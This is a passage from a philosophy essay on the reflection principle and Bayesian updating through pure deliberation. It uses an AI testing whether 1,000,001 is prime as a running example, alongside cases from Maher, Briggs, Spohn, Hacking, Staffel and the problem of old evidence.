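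The proof compares two quantities. Let q be a set of credences that the agent may end up with, Cr(q) its present credence that it will end up with q, and U(a, q) the expected utility of option a according to q.

Value of choosing now = the highest, over all options a, of Σ Cr(q) × U(a, q)

Value of thinking first = Σ Cr(q) × (the highest, over all options a, of U(a, q))

On the first line, the agent picks one option and keeps it whatever q turns out to be. On the second, it picks the best option for each q, which can't be worse. Reflection entitles the agent to use U(a, q) today because, supposing it will end up with q, it already evaluates its options using q.

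Suppose someone offers the AI a bet that pays 1 if its number is prime, at a price of 0.10. With a credence of 0.072 it should refuse, so the offer is worth nothing to it. If it can first try 2, 3 and 5, it has a 4/15 chance of reaching a credence of 0.271, at which the bet is worth 0.171 more than its price. Otherwise it finds a factor and refuses. The offer is now worth 4/15 × 0.171, or 0.046. More divisions make it worth more:

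| Primes the AI tries before choosing | Value of the offer |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 0.046 |
| All up to 13 | 0.053 |
| All up to 97 | 0.060 |
| All below 1,000 | 0.065 |

The guarantee doesn't hold without reflection. Maher imagines someone who can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. She thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so she shouldn't bet. She can also take a free pill that will make her certain of one result or the other. If she satisfied reflection, she would expect to win $1 by taking the pill and betting. But she knows the pill has no connection with the coin, so she expects to lose 50 cents that way and shouldn't take it.

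Maher thinks that she may violate reflection in her present opinions and need not trust the pill, but that under suitable conditions it would be irrational to go through with the change of credence. This version suits an agent that can decide whether and how to think. If it expects a line of reasoning to work like the pill, it should avoid that reasoning, even when it would take no time or effort.

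He also suggests that to regard a change of credence as learning just *is* to satisfy reflection with respect to it. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, similarly describes van Fraassen's principle as one about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general. But if reflection defines what the agent counts as learning, satisfying it can't also be independent evidence that a stretch of thinking was any good.

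### Does the argument cover thinking?

The proof refers only to the credences the agent may end up with, so it doesn't matter whether they come from observation or thought. Huttegger uses Skyrms's term *black-box learning* for cases where the agent can't specify in advance what it might learn, such as when someone is just going to think about a topic. Fletcher the detective can't list the flaws she might find in the evidence against Fred, but she can ask how confident she might be afterwards. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident of his guilt and sees a 10 per cent chance that a closer look will bring her down to 2 per cent. Then she should expect to be 99.8 per cent confident, on average, if the closer look doesn't bring her down to 2 per cent.

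Huttegger also derives reflection from accuracy, without mentioning bets or decisions. Suppose that an agent might reach a credence of r in some claim, but that its present credence in the claim, conditional on reaching r, is s. Judged by its present credences, it would do better to adopt s whenever it was about to adopt r. To do so, it only needs to be able to tell that it has arrived at r. The expected improvement in its Brier score is (r − s)² multiplied by the chance of reaching r. If the coin-tosser replaced its certainty with 0.5 each time, its expected score would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. An improvement of this kind is possible unless the agent's later credences satisfy reflection.

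Both arguments, however, assume that the agent's present credences are coherent, and a coherent agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic gains nothing by dividing. The figure of 0.046 and the probabilities behind it depend on the assumption that the AI is allowed to treat its number as a random one near a million. If it is, the proofs work just as they do for evidence.

Thinking is also rarely free. Suppose each division costs the AI 0.001. Once it has found that its number is odd, its credence is about 0.145, and it will buy the bet at 0.10 unless it finds a factor. Trying another prime d then helps only if d divides the number, in which case it saves the AI the 0.10. The chance of that is about 1/d, so the attempt is worth 0.10/d. That comes to 0.0143 for 7, 0.00103 for 97 and 0.00099 for 101. (Working this out takes thinking too, and an AI could easily spend more on the calculation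 than on the division.)

The cost affects how long the AI should think, but not what its credence should be when it stops. It should try every prime up to 97, stop at a credence of 0.60 and buy the bet. It will lose its 0.10, because 101 is the next prime on the list, but it is still right to stop.

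## When a thinker should not defer to its later credence

An agent that satisfies the reflection principle treats its later self as an expert on everything. Few later selves deserve such deference, and since the early 1990s philosophers have described many cases in which it would be foolish. The reason differs from case to case, and some of these reasons cannot apply to an agent that is only thinking.

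### How a later credence can mislead

In an example of David Christensen's, which Briggs retells, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it this afternoon, the reflection principle requires you to be 99 per cent confident this morning that you can fly. Homer's Ulysses, who gave van Fraassen's 1995 paper its title, similarly expects the Sirens' song to convince him that he should go to them. He doesn't treat this as a reason to go, and has his crew tie him to the mast.

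Maher gives an example of a much milder distortion. Your friend Persi is a magician so persuasive that you will believe whatever he tells you about how a fair coin landed. You are 90 per cent sure that he knows how it landed. If he reports heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows it, a 5 per cent chance that he guessed correctly and a 5 per cent chance that he guessed wrongly. So your credence in heads, given that you will become certain of heads, should be 0.95, but reflection requires 1. You are equally likely to become certain of tails, so your expected later credence in heads is 0.5, the same as your present one. You therefore violate reflection but still meet the martingale condition, like the coin-tosser, whereas the drug makes you violate both.

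Forgetting can also produce a violation. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and expect to forget this later. You will remember only that you eat spaghetti one night in ten, so your credence that you had it tonight will be 0.10. Expecting that later credence gives you no reason to doubt now that you are eating spaghetti.

Frank Arntzenius showed in 2003 that an agent can lose confidence like this without forgetting anything. Monks are taking you to Shangri-La, and a fair coin decides whether you go by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, the monks will replace your memories of it with memories of the mountains. The coin sends you by the mountains, so the monks don't change your memories. Your credence that you came by the mountains still drops from 1 to 1/2 when you arrive, since you would have the same memories either way.

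Another of his examples concerns a prisoner who loses track of time. Suppose a guard will switch off the light at midnight if a fair coin landed heads, and leave it on if it landed tails. At half past eleven the light is on, but the prisoner thinks it as likely as not that midnight has passed. The light is then twice as likely to be on given tails as given heads, so his credence in tails is 2/3. At six o'clock, when his credence was 1/2, he could have worked out that it would later be 2/3. He would have been wrong to adopt that credence at six, even though he reasons correctly throughout.

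An agent may also not know its own credence. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, describe someone who will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads, and will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her expected later credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, although her present credence is 0.5. She could correct this mismatch by noticing that she is still at 0.5 and inferring that the coin landed tails, but she may be unable to do so if she isn't sure what her credence is. Zollman and Dorst add that her actions will soon reveal it to her. If she turns down a ticket that costs 99 cents and pays $1 on heads, she can tell that she isn't certain of heads. The mismatch can persist only if her actions are an unreliable guide to her credences.

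Van Fraassen claimed that conditionalization entails reflection. Weisberg (2007) argues in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge* that neither principle entails the other, and that attempts to connect them depend on poor assumptions about how well people know their own minds. Rescorla points out that van Fraassen's argument requires the agent to be certain that she will conditionalize and that she will know her own credences when she does.

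### Reflection with an escape clause

Briggs repairs the principle with *Qualified Reflection*, which requires the same thing as the original, but only of an agent that is certain it will conditionalize and certain that whatever it learns will be true. This exempts any agent that expects a drug, a persuasive friend or a failing memory to interfere with its updating.

The repaired principle is a theorem under some idealizations, such as that the agent knows its own credences and that the things it might learn form a list of which exactly one will come true. Suppose exactly three items on the list would each bring its credence in A to 0.7. Since the agent will conditionalize, its present credence in A given each of the three is already 0.7. Since it will learn only truths, supposing that it will end up at 0.7 amounts to supposing that one of the three is true. Its present credence in A on that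 supposition is a weighted average of its credences given each of the three, so it is also 0.7.

Even with the restriction, some thinkers should defer to their expected later credence. In a case that Briggs adapts from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs holds that if the scientist expects to respond correctly to true evidence, she should lower her credence now rather than wait for the contrary evidence to arrive. I think this is right, and that LSQ is therefore not a reason to discard reflection altogether.

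For agents that fall outside the restriction, Briggs offers *Distorted Reflection*:

Cr(A given that my later credence in A will be r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the agent expects r to be too high, compared with the credence it would have if it conditionalized on the truth. In Persi's case, D is 0.05. For the drug, D is 0.99 minus your present credence that you can fly, so the formula leaves that credence unchanged. These answers are sensible, but as Briggs acknowledges, the formula is just a consequence of the probability axioms, so every coherent agent satisfies it, even one that expects to think badly.

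### Incoherence and self-doubt

If violating reflection is sometimes reasonable, something must be wrong with van Fraassen's Dutch strategy against people who do it. It is hard to say what without also discrediting the very similar strategy against people who don't conditionalize.

Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both P and not-P is incoherent, and can't be right about everything, whatever the world is like. Someone who believes *that she has* contradictory beliefs is self-doubting, but she could be right and may have good evidence for it. To tell which fault a set of bets exposes, Briggs takes the bets the agent actually makes and checks how they would pay in other possible worlds, including worlds where her credences are different. She is incoherent only if the bets lose in every world.

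With the bets on Table Hands, if the agent's credence on race morning isn't 1/3, the bookmaker never offers to buy anything back, and she loses. But the same three bets would leave her ahead in a world where her credence is 1/3 and the horse loses, just as they do when Rescorla's bookmaker misjudges her credence. She doesn't lose in every world, so by this test she is only self-doubting. For someone who fails to conditionalize, the bets depend on what she learns, and Briggs assumes that she can't be mistaken about that. Worlds where the evidence is different therefore don't count, and she loses in all the others.

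Mahtani (2012) objects in *Diachronic Dutch Books* that Briggs's test gives the wrong result when the agent knows her own credence. If she knows on race morning whether it is 1/3, her evidence rules out the worlds that kept her from failing the test, so the test now classes her as incoherent. But it is hard to believe that knowing her own credence could make her incoherent. Suppose that the spaghetti eater merely suspects that she will forget her dinner, and that someone will later offer her a bet on it, so that her response will reveal her credence to her. If she was coherent before we added the bet, she surely still is.

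Briggs accepted the result in correspondence that Mahtani quotes, replying that a coherent agent must know for certain that she will conditionalize, and that conditionalizing by luck isn't enough. Mahtani answers with a case of pure deliberation. A spectator at a chess game hears from an extremely reliable master that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. She knows the rules and can see the board, so she runs through the moves quickly and correctly works out which player it is. She is confident but not certain that she hasn't slipped, so she would be incoherent by Briggs's revised standard, as would nearly everyone who has ever checked a calculation.

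Mahtani concludes that the Dutch strategies against the two kinds of agent either both show incoherence or neither does. Her objection does not affect Qualified Reflection, which follows from the probability axioms without any bets. She agrees with Briggs that a coherent agent can violate the original principle, but she rejects Briggs's way of keeping one Dutch strategy while dropping the other.

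She later proposed another test in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2015). An agent is incoherent if it would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. By that standard, the Dutch book argument for the probability axioms succeeds, the one for reflection fails, and the one for conditionalization remains open. Rescorla agrees that the argument for reflection fails but rejects her reason. He says people bet on what a sentence means, so it doesn't matter how the bet would pay if "her credence is 1/3" meant something else.

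### Trusting an earlier self

An agent that expects to forget should not defer to its later self, but once it has forgotten, it has good reason to defer to its earlier one. Spohn proposes a backward-looking principle for this:

Later credence in A, given that my earlier credence in A was r = r

If you have forgotten when your dental appointment is, you can't sensibly say that it is probably on Wednesday but that yesterday you were probably sure it was on Tuesday. Spohn sees the same principle of deferring to earlier beliefs behind archives, museums and writing, which preserve what we expect to forget.

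The forward-looking principle applies to changes for the better, such as learning, and the backward-looking one to changes for the worse. If both applied to the same change, the earlier and later selves would each have to adopt the other's credence, so there could be no change. Spohn lets the agent judge which kind of change it faces, so its judgement determines which principle applies. In an example from Briggs, an agnostic considers a doctorate at a university whose professors hold that people may choose what to believe. She expects to leave 90 per cent confident that God exists. She should defer to the person she will become if she thinks the university would teach her to recognize evidence she now misses, but not if she thinks it would ruin her standards.

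Spohn doubts that any change of credence is neutral, neither for the better nor for the worse. He imagines being firmly convinced today that he will be in good health next year, and equally convinced of the opposite tomorrow, having only slept and learned nothing new. He would have to regard this change as arbitrary, and so as one for the worse. Thinking also changes credences without new information, but it isn't arbitrary, and Spohn can count a change made by thinking as one for the better if the agent trusts it. However, he restricts his principles to empirical claims and considers mathematics unsuited to these methods.

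He also leaves open what an agent should do about a change that mixes the two, such as forgetting some things and then learning others. The agent can't simply trust its earlier or later self. It would have to ask what it would have believed if it had learned the new things without forgetting the old ones. The same problem arises when someone forgets earlier steps halfway through a long proof.

### What remains for an agent that only thinks

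Conditionalizing changes nothing when no evidence arrives, so an agent that is certain it will conditionalize is also certain that deliberating won't change its credences. Qualified Reflection applies to this agent, but trivially. If the agent's credence in a claim is 0.072, the principle requires only that this credence be 0.072 on the supposition that it will still be 0.072 after deliberating.

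An agent that expects thinking to change its credences isn't certain that it will conditionalize, so the repaired principle, Qualified Reflection, doesn't apply to it. This is true both of an AI that divides 1,000,001 by one prime after another and of the AI that tosses a coin and believes the result. Qualified Reflection therefore can't be used to criticize or justify changes of credence that come from deliberation.

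Distorted Reflection also doesn't determine which of these two thinkers should defer to its later credence. With no evidence to conditionalize on, D is r minus the agent's present credence in A conditional on its reaching r. For the coin-tosser, D is 0.5 when r is 1. For the careful divider, D is 0 if it may treat its number as a random one near a million. D measures how far each agent trusts its own thinking, but we can't use it to determine how far the agent should trust it.

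The principle could apply to the divider again if we counted "7 does not divide 1,000,001" as something it learns, but then we would have to explain how a truth of arithmetic can be new information. The divider would also have to be certain that it will divide correctly. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, points out that even a cognitively perfect agent might be uncertain that it is perfect. An AI that never makes mistakes could have the same uncertainty, and then the principle wouldn't apply to it.

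### Faults that need no outside cause

A drug is something that happens to a thinker, and so is a persuasive magician. But each has a counterpart in thinking alone.

Motivated reasoning distorts credences much as LSQ does, though usually less severely. For example, the AI that resists bad news lowers its credence that a number is prime only to 0.05 when it finds a factor. If it knows this about itself, its current credence that the number is prime, conditional on ending up at 0.05, should be 0. Unlike someone who has taken a drug, the AI may be able to stop reasoning this way.

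An AI that loses track of its steps is like the prisoner who loses track of the hours. Suppose an AI foresees that after dividing by 2, 3 and 5, it won't remember whether it has also tried 7, 11 and 13. Before considering that it has found no factor, it will think it equally likely that it has done three divisions or six. If it has found no factor, its credence that the number is prime should be 0.271 after three divisions and 0.377 after six, so its uncertainty will lead it to a credence of about 0.32. It shouldn't defer to that credence in advance, because it knows now that it will have done only three divisions. Written working solves the problem as long as the AI consults it, and in doing so the AI follows Spohn's backward-looking principle.

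Errors also accumulate, and they needn't cancel out. Suppose an AI tries dividing a number by all 168 primes below 1,000, with an independent 1 per cent chance of error on each division, and stops as soon as it seems to have found a factor. It will reject a prime if it errs even once, which will happen about 82 per cent of the time, but it will pass a number that isn't prime only if it errs on every prime that divides it. If the AI ignores the possibility of error and becomes certain of whatever it finds, its expected final credence that the number is prime is about 0.014, far below its initial 0.072. Yet its initial credence that the number is prime, conditional on its later becoming certain that it isn't, should be about 0.06, hardly lower than 0.072.

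The AI can fix most of this with little computation by using multiplication to check each supposed factor. But an agent can't always count on finding such a check, and its mistakes may not balance. Briggs discusses "Rational Joe", a character invented by Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock. Joe sometimes misjudges his evidence, but he satisfies reflection because he expects to overestimate it as much as he underestimates it. Briggs regards an agent's agreement with reflection as something of a lucky coincidence when its expected errors balance only because it has no idea which way it will go wrong.

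Violating the martingale condition can be better than satisfying it. Suppose an AI becomes certain that its number isn't prime if 2, 3 or 5 divides it, but keeps its credence of 0.072 if none of them does. Its expected later credence is 0.019, which violates the condition, but its expected Brier score improves from 0.067 to 0.063. It could satisfy the condition by ignoring its divisions, though it would lose that improvement. Zollman and Dorst make the same point about the woman with the coin, who could satisfy reflection by ignoring heads whenever it comes up. The AI would do better to learn from the failed divisions too, which would lower its expected score to 0.053.

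### Credences about one's own choices

Thinking can change what the thinker will do, though it can't change whether a number is prime. Suppose the employee from the bicycle example starts out 50 per cent confident that he will ask for a raise today, thinks it over, and decides to ask. His credence that he will ask is now close to 1 because he made up his mind, not because he discovered that he was going to ask.

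Brian Skyrms models this process as a series of adjustments. The agent starts with a credence in each of its options, calculates their expected utilities, and becomes more confident that it will take the options that look better than average. This can change the expected utilities, since what the agent is likely to do may be evidence about what others will do. The agent then recalculates, and repeats the process until its credences stop changing. The martingale condition fits this model badly. If the employee can foresee that his credence will rise to 1, the condition requires it to be 1 already, which leaves him nothing to decide.

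Isaac Levi argues that an agent still deliberating about what to do can't assign probabilities to its own options, so there is no credence here to adjust. One of the arguments for this is that if someone offers the employee a bet that he will ask for a raise, he can make sure of winning by asking, so the odds he accepts don't measure how likely he thinks it is. Reflection would then not apply to an agent's credences about its own options. If Skyrms is right instead, reflection does apply, but a predictable drift needn't be a mistake. An AI that estimates how likely it is to answer "prime" is partly in the employee's position, because it will choose its answer. But it doesn't choose whether the number *is* prime, so its credence about that isn't exempt on these grounds.

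## Thinking as a way of learning logical facts

The statistician L. J. Savage imagined someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, the bettor would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Suppose he wins $10 for naming the digit correctly. A guess has a one in ten chance of being right, so it is worth $1, and computing the digit would add $9. If the computation costs $20, he should guess. But the theory requires a credence of 1 in the right digit and 0 in the other nine, so it doesn't allow him to be uncertain about the digit.

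Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the time and effort that thinking takes without paradox. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking answered that the difficulty arises for every logical consequence of what an agent knows, not just for facts about π.

The probability axioms require an agent to give credence 1 to whatever follows from claims it is certain of. *Bayesianism in Math* (2021) points out that claims the axioms of mathematics neither imply nor rule out can have probabilities between 0 and 1, but conditionalizing on a theorem cannot change those probabilities, because the theorem is already certain.

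Giving probabilities only to claims that are easy to deduce or refute would not help the bettor. The remote digit would then have no probability of its own, only upper and lower bounds taken from the claims that do. Those bounds would not be useful, because the claims all have a probability of 0 or 1.

### Making room for ignorance

I. J. Good accepted that some probabilities change through calculation alone, and called them "evolving" in 1968 and later "dynamic". In one of his examples, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from a given position, but a player's probability that White can do so rightly changes as she looks further ahead. Good's account describes this change well but doesn't specify how far her probability should move.

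Good also invented the Statistician's Stooge, an assistant who sees all the data and passes on only part of it. Suppose the stooge holds the AI's number, tells the AI only that it is near a million, and reports on request whether a given prime divides it. The AI can then coherently start with a credence of 0.072 and treat each report as ordinary evidence. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, list the stooge among the existing replies to Savage but note that the agent no longer uses its total evidence. An AI that can see that the number is 1,000,001 would have to act as if it didn't know this.

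Seidenfeld and colleagues instead propose tolerating some incoherence and using its size as a guide. A simple measure is the largest loss that a bookmaker can guarantee, divided by the total stakes. If the bettor has a credence of 0.1 in each digit, a bookmaker who knows the right one can buy a $1 bet on it from him for 10 cents. The bettor is then bound to lose 90 cents, so his rate of incoherence is 0.9. The measure distinguishes small faults from large ones, but the AI can't use it to judge whether its thinking is going well. On the claim that 1,000,001 is prime, the AI's rate equals its credence, so the rate rises from 0.072 to 0.60 while the AI does everything right.

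On the betting argument for coherence, credences are irrational if they guarantee a loss. Hacking's more fundamental repair is to change which possible worlds the guarantee has to cover. If only the actual world counted, every losing bet would be irrational, and if all and only the logically possible worlds counted, every bet against a theorem would be. Hacking instead counts the *personally possible* worlds, roughly those the agent hasn't yet ruled out by looking or thinking. A world in which 1,000,001 is prime is personally possible for the AI until it tries dividing that number by 101.

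Philosophers have since developed this idea into two norms. One governs an agent's credences at a single time. It must be possible to give each personally possible world a weight, with the weights summing to 1, so that the agent's credence in every claim equals the total weight of the worlds where the claim is true. The ordinary probability axioms then come to constrain the agent only as it notices the logical connections between claims. Take an agent with credences in A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B" but the agent hasn't noticed. All eight combinations of true and false are possible for it, and any credences are allowed, even a lower one in C than in A. Once it notices that C is "A or B", four combinations remain. Its credence in C must now be at least as high as its credence in A and in B, and no higher than their sum. If it then notices that A and B exclude each other, its credence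 in C must equal the sum.

The other norm governs learning. The agent drops the worlds it has ruled out and scales up the weights of the rest, just as it would after an observation.

So an AI *may* treat 1,000,001 as a random number near a million, as the calculations so far have assumed. However, the norm would equally allow a first credence of 0.9. The case for 0.072 needs another basis, such as calibration, since an AI that gave 0.9 to every number of that size would be wrong far too often.

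### Too little logic or too much

Skipper and Bjerring object that Hacking's agents need not be able to reason at all. His view doesn't require an agent to have ruled out any particular world, so someone who has never noticed that "it's raining" follows from "it's raining and cold" can't be criticized. As Ellery Eells put it, a person counts as rational on this view as long as he is unaware of his incoherence.

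The natural fix is to exclude any world that breaks an *obvious* rule of inference, and Skipper and Bjerring show that this brings back logical omniscience. Consider a world where the axioms of arithmetic are true and 1,000,001 is prime. A proof leads from the axioms to the conclusion that the number isn't prime, and every step of it is obvious. Somewhere along the proof, this world must contain the premises of a step but not its conclusion, so the fix excludes it. The same goes for every other logically impossible world in which a proof fails. (They find a similar fault in Daniel Garber's model, which confines the agent to a small language, because even a small language contains tautologies too complex for anyone to recognise.)

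Hacking's defenders can reply using Good's theorem about free information. An agent that doesn't think is open to criticism whenever the expected gain from thinking outweighs the time and effort it takes. A logic teacher who is unsure of a simple tautology has no excuse, because she could check it in a moment, but a student in his first week may have one. The reply also explains the appeal of logical omniscience. If reasoning took an agent no time or effort, it ought to do all of it, though observing things might still take some. But the agent's own credences determine the expected gain, so someone who is certain, for no good reason, that a check would turn up nothing has no reason by this standard to make it.

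Skipper and Bjerring's own proposal places no logical constraints on the worlds and instead applies logic to the credences the agent can reach by reasoning. They measure the agent's resources by n, the number of inference steps it can perform. This ranges from zero, for an agent that can infer nothing, to unlimited, for one that can infer everything that follows logically. If B follows from A within n steps, then some n-step stretch of reasoning will leave the agent at least as confident of B as it now is of A.

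Berto and Jago complain that this describes what an agent can infer and not what it should. Skipper and Bjerring reply that an agent that drew every inference within its reach would clutter its mind with trivialities, and that formal epistemology doesn't specify which evidence people should gather either. Their reply seems fair, but the model has a worse limitation for changes of credence. Reasoning only adds claims to a world, and the world keeps its weight, so an agent's credence in an ordinary claim can rise through reasoning but never fall. When the AI finds that 101 divides its number, its credence in "not prime" can go to 1, but its credence in "prime" stays at 0.60. Such an agent would break the martingale condition whenever its reasoning had any chance of raising a credence.

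### How the martingale condition comes back

Hacking's approach does better here. Suppose the AI has tried 2, 3 and 5 without finding a factor, so its credence that the number is prime is 0.271. It is about to try 7, and its credence that 7 will divide the number is 1/7. If 7 does, its credence in "prime" goes to 0, and otherwise it goes to 0.271 × 7/6, or 0.316. Then:

Cr(prime) = 1/7 × 0 + 6/7 × 0.316 = 0.271

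This is the law of total probability, used as in the proof for observations. The only difference is that the AI can now be unsure whether 7 divides 1,000,001. When the result of a computation is uncertain, learning it works like learning anything else, so the agent's expected later credence must equal its present one. For example, the credence of Savage's bettor that the digit is a 7 has a one in ten chance of going to 1 and a nine in ten chance of going to 0, so his expected later credence is 0.1, the same as his present one.

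It doesn't matter that he may slip, as long as he treats what he has learned as "my calculation gave a 7" rather than "the digit is a 7". Suppose his calculation goes wrong 5 per cent of the time, and is then equally likely to give any of the nine wrong digits. His credence in 7 should be 0.95 if it gives a 7, and about 0.0056 if it gives any other digit. His expected later credence is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.0056, which equals his original credence of 0.1. This also makes it easier to meet Briggs's requirement that an agent learn only truths, because "my calculation gave a 7" is true even if the digit is a 3.

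The price is that the agent needs credences about what its own thinking will yield. An AI that is about to divide by 7 has them, because there are only two possible results and it knows roughly how often each one comes up. Many thinkers have no such figures, and the norm for learning then asks for less. Suppose an agent is about to work out whether A and B are both true, and has made the following plan:

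| | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence now | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| If A and B are both true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| If they aren't | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The agent has no stated credence that A and B are both true. Still, if the middle row gets a weight of 1/6 and the bottom row 5/6, the weighted average of the planned credences equals the present credence in all three columns, so a bookmaker can't guarantee the agent a loss. If the agent planned to move to 0.3 in A instead of 0.1 on the unfavourable result, both of its possible later credences in A would be above 0.25. No weights would then work, and a bookmaker could guarantee it a loss. So even an agent without credences about its results must keep its present credences within the range of its planned ones, much as in van Fraassen's General Reflection Principle.

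Even this assumes that the agent can list the possible results, which Fletcher couldn't do. To do its calculation, the AI also had to see that its number is either prime and divisible by 7, prime and not divisible by 7, or not prime, and then work out a credence for each case. On Hacking's view, the law of total probability binds the AI only after it has seen how these claims are logically related. The martingale condition depends on that law, so it binds an agent only as far as the agent has noticed the relevant connections.

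### Repairing an incoherent pair

Thinking can show an agent something she hadn't asked about. Suppose Fletcher has a credence of 0.4 that Fred was at the scene and fired the gun, and a credence of 0.3 that he was at the scene. She formed these credences on different days and has never compared them. When she does, she sees that at least one of them has to change, because Fred can't have been at the scene and fired the gun without having been at the scene.

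Conditionalization describes her change of credence badly. If A is "Fred was at the scene" and B is "Fred fired the gun", then for her to have had these credences under Hacking's norm, she must have given a weight of at least 0.1 to worlds where "A and B" is true but A is false. If she drops those worlds and scales up the rest, her new credence will be between 0.33 and 0.50 in A, and between 0 and 0.33 in "A and B". Her old credences don't determine the exact values. It is also hard to believe that she ever gave a 10 per cent chance to Fred's having fired the gun at the scene without being there, when she just hadn't compared the two claims.

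Other methods give other answers:

| Method | Credence in A | Credence in "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the impossible worlds and rescale | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.33 |
| Add A to every world that contains "A and B", as in Skipper and Bjerring's model | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Move to the nearest coherent pair | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Accuracy favours the last row. If we measure inaccuracy by adding the Brier scores of the two credences, moving to 0.35 and 0.35 lowers the total from 0.85 to 0.845 if A and B are both true, from 0.65 to 0.545 if only A is, and from 0.25 to 0.245 if A is false. Fletcher is therefore sure to become more accurate, whatever Fred did. Other pairs also guarantee an improvement, but all of them put A between about 0.35 and 0.40 and "A and B" between about 0.30 and 0.35, and neither of the other methods ever produces such a pair.

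But a guaranteed improvement can be very small, and Fletcher may know something that isn't reflected in the two numbers. Suppose her 0.4 rests on a long interview with a witness who says he saw Fred fire, while her 0.3 was a guess she made before she met him. Then she should raise her credence in A to at least 0.4, and it would be silly to split the difference. If the guess was about the shooting and the careful work was about Fred's whereabouts, she should lower her credence in "A and B" instead. No rule that takes only the numbers as input can distinguish these cases. The norm for repair seems to be that the agent must make its credences coherent on the claims it has compared, by changing the credence with the weaker support.

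According to *Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel argues that non-ideal thinkers should approximate the Bayesian ideal because they gain more of its benefits as they get closer. If Fletcher moves her credences only to 0.34 in A and 0.37 in "A and B", the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee falls from 0.10 to 0.03. This gives her a reason to close the gap, but it doesn't settle whether she should raise her credence in A or lower her credence in "A and B".

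The martingale condition barely constrains a repair like this. Fletcher could not have worked out in advance where her credences would go without comparing them, and by comparing them she would already have been repairing them. The condition does apply if she knows her own habits. If she has learned that she tends to overrate detailed stories, she can foresee that her 0.4 will probably come down when she checks it, so she should lower it now.

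### Credences that are only passing through

Perhaps Fletcher's credences needn't have met these standards while she was still thinking. Staffel distinguishes *terminal attitudes*, which conclude an agent's reasoning about what its evidence supports, from *transitional attitudes*, which the agent holds towards possible answers before it finishes reasoning. Whether an attitude is terminal depends on the question it answers, not just on when the agent forms it. In one of Staffel's examples, the cigarette ends at the murder scene are filtered Camels, and Fletcher has only ever seen Fred smoke unfiltered ones. She becomes very confident that Fred didn't drop the cigarette ends. That credence is terminal because it concludes her reasoning about where they came from, even though her credence that Fred is the murderer is still transitional. Likewise, the AI's conclusion that 7 doesn't divide the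 number is terminal, even though its credence of 0.316 is transitional.

Staffel describes transitional attitudes as "throwaway". People don't usually revise their other opinions in light of these attitudes, and they avoid acting on them unless time runs out, as it did for Una in her logic test. If asked for an opinion halfway through deliberation, they would often rather say that they can't tell yet. In *Unfinished Business*, Staffel argues that transitional attitudes have different conditions of rationality from conclusions. The book calls the two kinds of rationality *pro tem* and *pro toto*, roughly "for the time being" and "on the whole".

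The AI that stops at 0.60, because another division isn't worth the computation, bets on that credence. A moment earlier, when it might have gone on dividing, the same credence was plainly transitional. If quite different norms had applied to it then, the AI might have to revise it on stopping, although it has learned nothing and made no mistake, which can't be right. Staffel could reply that the credence is still transitional and that the AI is merely acting on it, like Una. The norms would then differ in what a credence has to fit. A transitional credence has to fit the evidence as far as the agent has evaluated it, and a conclusion has to fit the fully evaluated evidence. This explains why Fletcher's 90 per cent confidence in Fred's guilt was reasonable at first glance and would have been unreasonable as a verdict. But Hacking's approach explains it with a single norm, applied first to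 a larger set of worlds and then to a smaller one.

The distinction is more useful for incoherence. An agent can blamelessly hold clashing credences of 0.4 and 0.3 while it is still comparing them, but it would be at fault if it noticed the clash and left them as its conclusions. The distinction also weakens the betting argument, because a bookmaker can't exploit an agent's credences along the way if the agent refuses all bets until it has finished thinking.

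It does not weaken the argument from accuracy, which does not depend on a bookmaker. The AI that resists bad news drops only to 0.05 when it finds a factor, but by its own present credences it would expect to be more accurate if it dropped to 0. This holds whether it plans to stop there or keep dividing. The fact that a credence is transitional can excuse an agent for missing connections it hasn't noticed yet, but not for a bias it can already foresee.

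## Old evidence and newly found explanations

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the sun, shifts forward a little each century, slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein found in 1915 that general relativity predicts the extra advance. The result made him more confident of the theory, and he wrote that it gave him heart palpitations.

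Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, pointed out that conditionalization leaves no room for his gain in confidence. Let H be general relativity and E the extra advance. By Bayes' theorem:

Cr(H given E) = Cr(H) × Cr(E given H) / Cr(E)

Einstein was already certain of E, so Cr(E) and Cr(E given H) are both 1, and the right-hand side equals Cr(H). Even if his credence in E was only 0.99, conditionalizing on E could raise a credence in H from 0.200 to at most 0.202. Copernicus and Newton also argued from facts that astronomers had known for years, so the problem affects a good deal of the history of science.

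Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, separates a static version of the problem from a dynamic one. A physicist today has known for years that relativity accounts for Mercury's orbit, so the orbit no longer changes her confidence in the theory. The static problem is to explain what she means when she still calls the orbit good evidence. The dynamic problem is to explain why Einstein's confidence in relativity should have gone up when he calculated that it accounts for the orbit. His calculation is a case of pure deliberation, so a norm for changes of credence has to cover it.

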